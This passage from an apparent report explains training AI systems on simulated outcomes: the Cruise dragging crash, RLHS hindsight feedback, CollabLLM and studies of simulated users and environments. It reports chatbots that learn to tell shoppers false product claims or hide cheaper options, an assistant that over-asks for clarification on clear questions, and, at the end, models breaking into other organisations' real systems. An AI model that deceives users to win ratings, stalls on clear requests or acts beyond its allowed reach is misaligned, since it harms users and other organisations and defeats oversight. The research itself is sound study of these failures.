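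Domain randomisation might not have helped, because people are unlikely to include a situation in a simulator if they consider it far-fetched. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether a car could be expected to track a pedestrian through such a crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) confirmed that the taxi had tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). One of its complaints was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video showing the dragging but had not pointed it out.

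In November, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. Cruise, as quoted by the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, said that after some collisions a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". It said this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

Engineers designed the pullover rule rather than having the car learn it from people's preferences, so the crash is evidence about planning with a wrong world model, not about learning the wrong reward. But human feedback might not have prevented the crash. Raters comparing simulated collisions in which nobody was ever trapped would have had good reason to prefer the cars that pulled over.

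## Language models trained on predicted or simulated consequences

A language model acts by writing text, and most of the consequences depend on what a reader does next. Suppose a chatbot tells a shopper that a cheap television has 8K resolution, and the shopper buys the television and rates the conversation five out of five. The rating is partly a forecast of how the purchase will turn out. If the television doesn't have 8K resolution, the forecast was wrong, but training on the rating still rewards the reply.

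The people in the ledge examples held their false beliefs before the robot acted, but a chatbot can create a false belief with the same reply that the person is about to rate. Training on immediate ratings then favours the replies that make people most optimistic, whether or not those replies are true.

### Rating before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call immediate ratings foresight feedback and propose replacing them with hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing what happened. Let m be the chatbot's reply, a the action that the user takes after reading it, and U(o) the value to the user of an outcome o. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback measure

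foresight value = Σ P_rater(o | a, m) × U(o)

hindsight value = Σ P_model(o | a) × U(o)

The rater's expectations depend on the reply, so a chatbot can raise its foresight value by sounding more positive, even if nothing else changes. The hindsight value uses an outcome predicted by a world model that does not take the reply as input, so the reply can affect this value only by changing what the user does.

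Here the user can read every word of the conversation and still misjudge its consequences. This differs from cases where the user has false beliefs about what the assistant did, for example because the assistant hid an error message.

Real outcomes can take months to appear and may be harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them:

1. A simulated customer talks to two chatbots and decides what to buy from each.
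2. A world model predicts the result of each purchase, such as whether the television has the feature the customer needs.
3. An evaluator looks at the conversations and the results, then picks the better service.
4. The chatbot trains on these choices.

### What happened in the simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each customer had one strict requirement and chose among three options. The chatbot had access to each option's price and eight features, although some features were marked as unspecified. The customer had to ask the chatbot about the features.

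A purchase that failed the requirement had a true utility of −1. Any other purchase had a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1. Buying nothing scored 0. Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The chatbots were smaller Llama models.

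These are the shopping results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been much better off buying nothing. As training went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The same happened in the restaurant and course tasks.

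In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. A third cost $1,010, but its listing didn't specify the resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the $1,010 television had 8K, and the customer chose it. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 television.

Training on immediate feedback also did some harm outside the shopping task. On a separate test of recognising false statements in answers to questions, it lowered accuracy from 57% to 50%, while accuracy after training with hindsight was 58%.

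*RLHS* also includes a study in which 200 people shopped in ten of these scenarios with help from one of two chatbots. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to keep the item.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
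| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The difference in true utility was highly significant (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but with only ten scenarios, it is less certain that the result extends to other products.

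Liang and colleagues measured harm to people's choices, but the purchases were imaginary, so nobody lost money. The harmful training signal also came from a language model rather than human raters. To check this substitution, they asked 30 people to compare two chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The language model agreed with the majority in all ten, which is encouraging but also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%.

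*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the same chatbots and found that this kind of training systematically increased their disregard for truth. This supports the diagnosis, but it isn't an independent replication because the models were the same.

In the shopping task, an evaluator with access to the listing could have caught the lie more simply, without simulating anything, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact about the present. Hindsight is more useful when nobody can look up the answer in advance, as with career or medical advice, but a world model is also most likely to be wrong in those cases.

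### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the world model is inaccurate, because the model's errors don't depend on the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. This holds as long as the user's action stays the same. But replies also influence actions, and a chatbot can benefit from steering users towards an action whose results the world model overestimates.

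Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to clear a blocked gutter or pay someone to do it. As in the ledge example, clearing it safely is worth 6, a fall is worth −100, and paying someone is worth 2. The true chance of a fall is 5%. The user will climb the ladder if the chatbot says it is safe and will pay someone otherwise.

| Feedback | Score for "pay someone" | Score for "it's safe, do it yourself" |
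|---|---|---|
| Immediate, from a rater who believes the reply | 2 | 6 |
| Hindsight, with a 1% chance of a fall in the world model | 2 | 4.9 |
| Hindsight, with the correct 5% | 2 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the chatbot still learns to tell people that the ladder is safe. This is model exploitation again, except that the agent acts through a person.

Even a perfect world model can produce the wrong reward if the evaluator sees only one simulated outcome for each reply. The climb ends safely 95% of the time, and a safe climb is better than paying. An evaluator who always picks the better outcome will therefore favour the reassuring reply in 95% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula will give it a reward about 2.9 points higher. If the chance of a fall were 30%, the reassuring reply would still win 70% of comparisons, although climbing would be worth −25.8. Designers could reduce this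 problem by showing the evaluator many outcomes at once, or the probability of each.

These harms are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. In the shopping tasks, a product either met the requirement or didn't, and there were no rare accidents.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a test with a weaker world model. When the small chatbot's own model predicted the outcomes, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large model and −0.71 for immediate feedback. The gap between 0.12 and 0.18 could be due to chance. Liang and colleagues did not deliberately introduce systematic errors, so the result doesn't show how wrong a world model can be before the method fails.

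Incomplete outcomes did cause a failure. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and suitable ones cost $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight claimed the $950 model was the only suitable one. The customer bought it and paid $180 too much. During training, customers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement but not what they had missed, so the chatbot was not reliably penalized for hiding cheaper options.

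A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that ignoring everything after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is about 3.1 points for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. It covers only the error from leaving out rewards after the cut-off, and assumes that the outcomes before the cut-off are correct.

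### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Often the most immediate consequence of a reply is the user's next message. A clarifying question may look less helpful than a complete answer but save the user from correcting wrong guesses later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a language model to take this into account. They score a reply by the average quality of the conversations that might follow it:

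value of a reply = average over possible continuations of the score for the whole conversation

A second language model plays the user and generates the continuations. The score rewards task success and engaging conversation, and penalises long conversations. Simulating whole conversations takes a lot of compute, so the method simulates only a few turns ahead. Two turns gave a good balance between quality and compute.

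In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. The CollabLLM model first asked about such choices. A judge that rated only the immediate reply preferred the ordinary model's answer, but the question scored much higher when replies were rated using simulated continuations of the conversation.

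In simulated tests, the best version improved task performance over the strongest alternative by an average of 18.5% in relative terms. In mathematics, for instance, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

In a study of 201 people writing documents, the method also raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%, compared with the original model. This is good evidence that training on simulated conversations can help real people, at least with writing.

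However, the trained model sometimes asked for clarification unnecessarily. On a separate set of questions, it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%, though it also asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. A simulated user who never gets impatient could encourage this, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether that was the cause.

### Training with the wrong kind of user

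*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) describes the user as the transition function of a conversation. The state is the conversation so far, the assistant's action is a reply, and the user's response determines the next state. A simulated user is therefore a world model, and its unrealistic responses are errors in the modeled dynamics.

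To measure the effect of such errors, Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and kept the scoring method the same. The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages people wrote to chatbots.

They then tested each assistant with both kinds of simulated user. Other language models scored the conversations out of 100:

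| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Assistant trained with the role-playing user | Assistant trained with the user based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Based on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

Training with the role-playing user raised the score by 20 points in conversations with that user, but by only 12 points with the more realistic one.

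The gain from training with the role-playing user disappeared when real people used the assistant. Suh and colleagues asked 283 people to write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained on more realistic responses to the original 58.1% of the time.

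In this study, training with the unrealistic user was therefore wasted, but people did not find the resulting assistant worse than the original. An assistant could also learn tricks that work on simulated users and harm real ones, though the study didn't find this.

A larger language model didn't make the role-playing user significantly more useful for training. Making the other simulator larger did help, perhaps because a larger model could learn more from the real messages. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics or coding, where success depends less on how the user responds.

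It is not obvious why CollabLLM succeeded with a role-playing user when this assistant didn't. The two projects used different language models and scores. CollabLLM also looked only a few turns ahead during training, so errors in the simulated conversation had less time to build up.

Suh and colleagues warn that a realistic simulator may become less realistic as training changes the assistant, because the simulator then has to predict how people would respond to replies unlike those in its data.

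### How far simulated users are from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. Both groups brought the same 165 customer-service problems, such as changing a flight or returning an order, to the same AI agent.

The agent solved 63.6% of the problems when the customers were people. It did better when most general-purpose language models played the customers, solving up to 77.8%. With the model that produced the highest score, the simulated failure rate would be 22.2% instead of 36.4%, missing nearly two-fifths of the failures.

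Simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give all the relevant details at once, stay polite and cooperate when the agent made mistakes. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. But the agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than it did with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

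More capable models didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically. In a small test, prompting a simulator with instructions based on the study's findings made some of its behavior more humanlike but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

Simulated users are also unreliable raters. GPT-5.1, the simulated user that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, rated the agent too high on how natural it seemed and whether a customer would use it again, and slightly too low on whether it had completed the task. Training an agent on these ratings could reward a pleasant manner too much, although the study didn't train one.

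An automatic check of the company's database often disagreed with people's judgments, so it could not replace them. Of the conversations that failed the check, people considered 71% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Flaws in the check may explain some of this disagreement, but customers can also be wrong, because they can't see whether the agent has really processed a refund.

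The gap doesn't always make agents look better. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted shopping problems by how often an agent solved them for a simulated user in five attempts, then gave them to people in four countries. These are the results for two of the six difficulty levels in the United States:

| Success with the simulated user | Success with people |
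|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

Across all six levels, the average success rate was 45.2% with people and 50% with the simulated user. These averages differ by only about 5 points because much larger gaps in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The average absolute gap was 15.1 points.

Part of the result for the hardest problems may come from how the problems were sorted. If the agent solves a problem 30% of the time, it has a 17% chance of failing all five attempts, and such a problem would look easier on a second test even with the same simulated user. This doesn't explain the result at the 60% level, where the agent did worse with people.

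The errors also affected some groups more than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Training might increase the second group's disadvantage by teaching agents to serve people who write like the simulated users, but Seshadri and colleagues tested agents without training them.

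### Environments simulated by a language model

Language models can also simulate websites, search engines and other software that an agent uses. The agent sends a command, and the language model writes what the software might return. This lets developers create unusual situations cheaply, without exposing real accounts or files to an untrained agent.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained agents in 4,000 simulated environments of a kind its world model had not seen in training. The agents' scores rose by 4.3 and 7.1 points on two outside benchmarks. Deliberately adding difficulties that real software rarely produces led to gains of 12.3 and 16.3 points on two others. For search tasks, training in this controlled simulation worked better than training with a live search engine.

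Some of the simulated worlds were entirely fictional. An agent trained on false search results about real people or places might remember those results as facts. Using invented names and places avoids this. The agents still improved at real searches, so a simulator can teach a useful skill even when it is wrong about particular facts.

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), one language model both simulates the environment and decides the reward, so a single mistake may affect both. If the model wrongly predicts that a command deletes only temporary files, it may report that the cleanup succeeded and reward the agent. The agent would then learn to use a command that destroys real data. This harm is plausible, and it resembles the case of the text game in which an agent earned ten points for an impossible dance.

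Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a different mistake led a model to break into other organisations' real computer systems. In each case, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.
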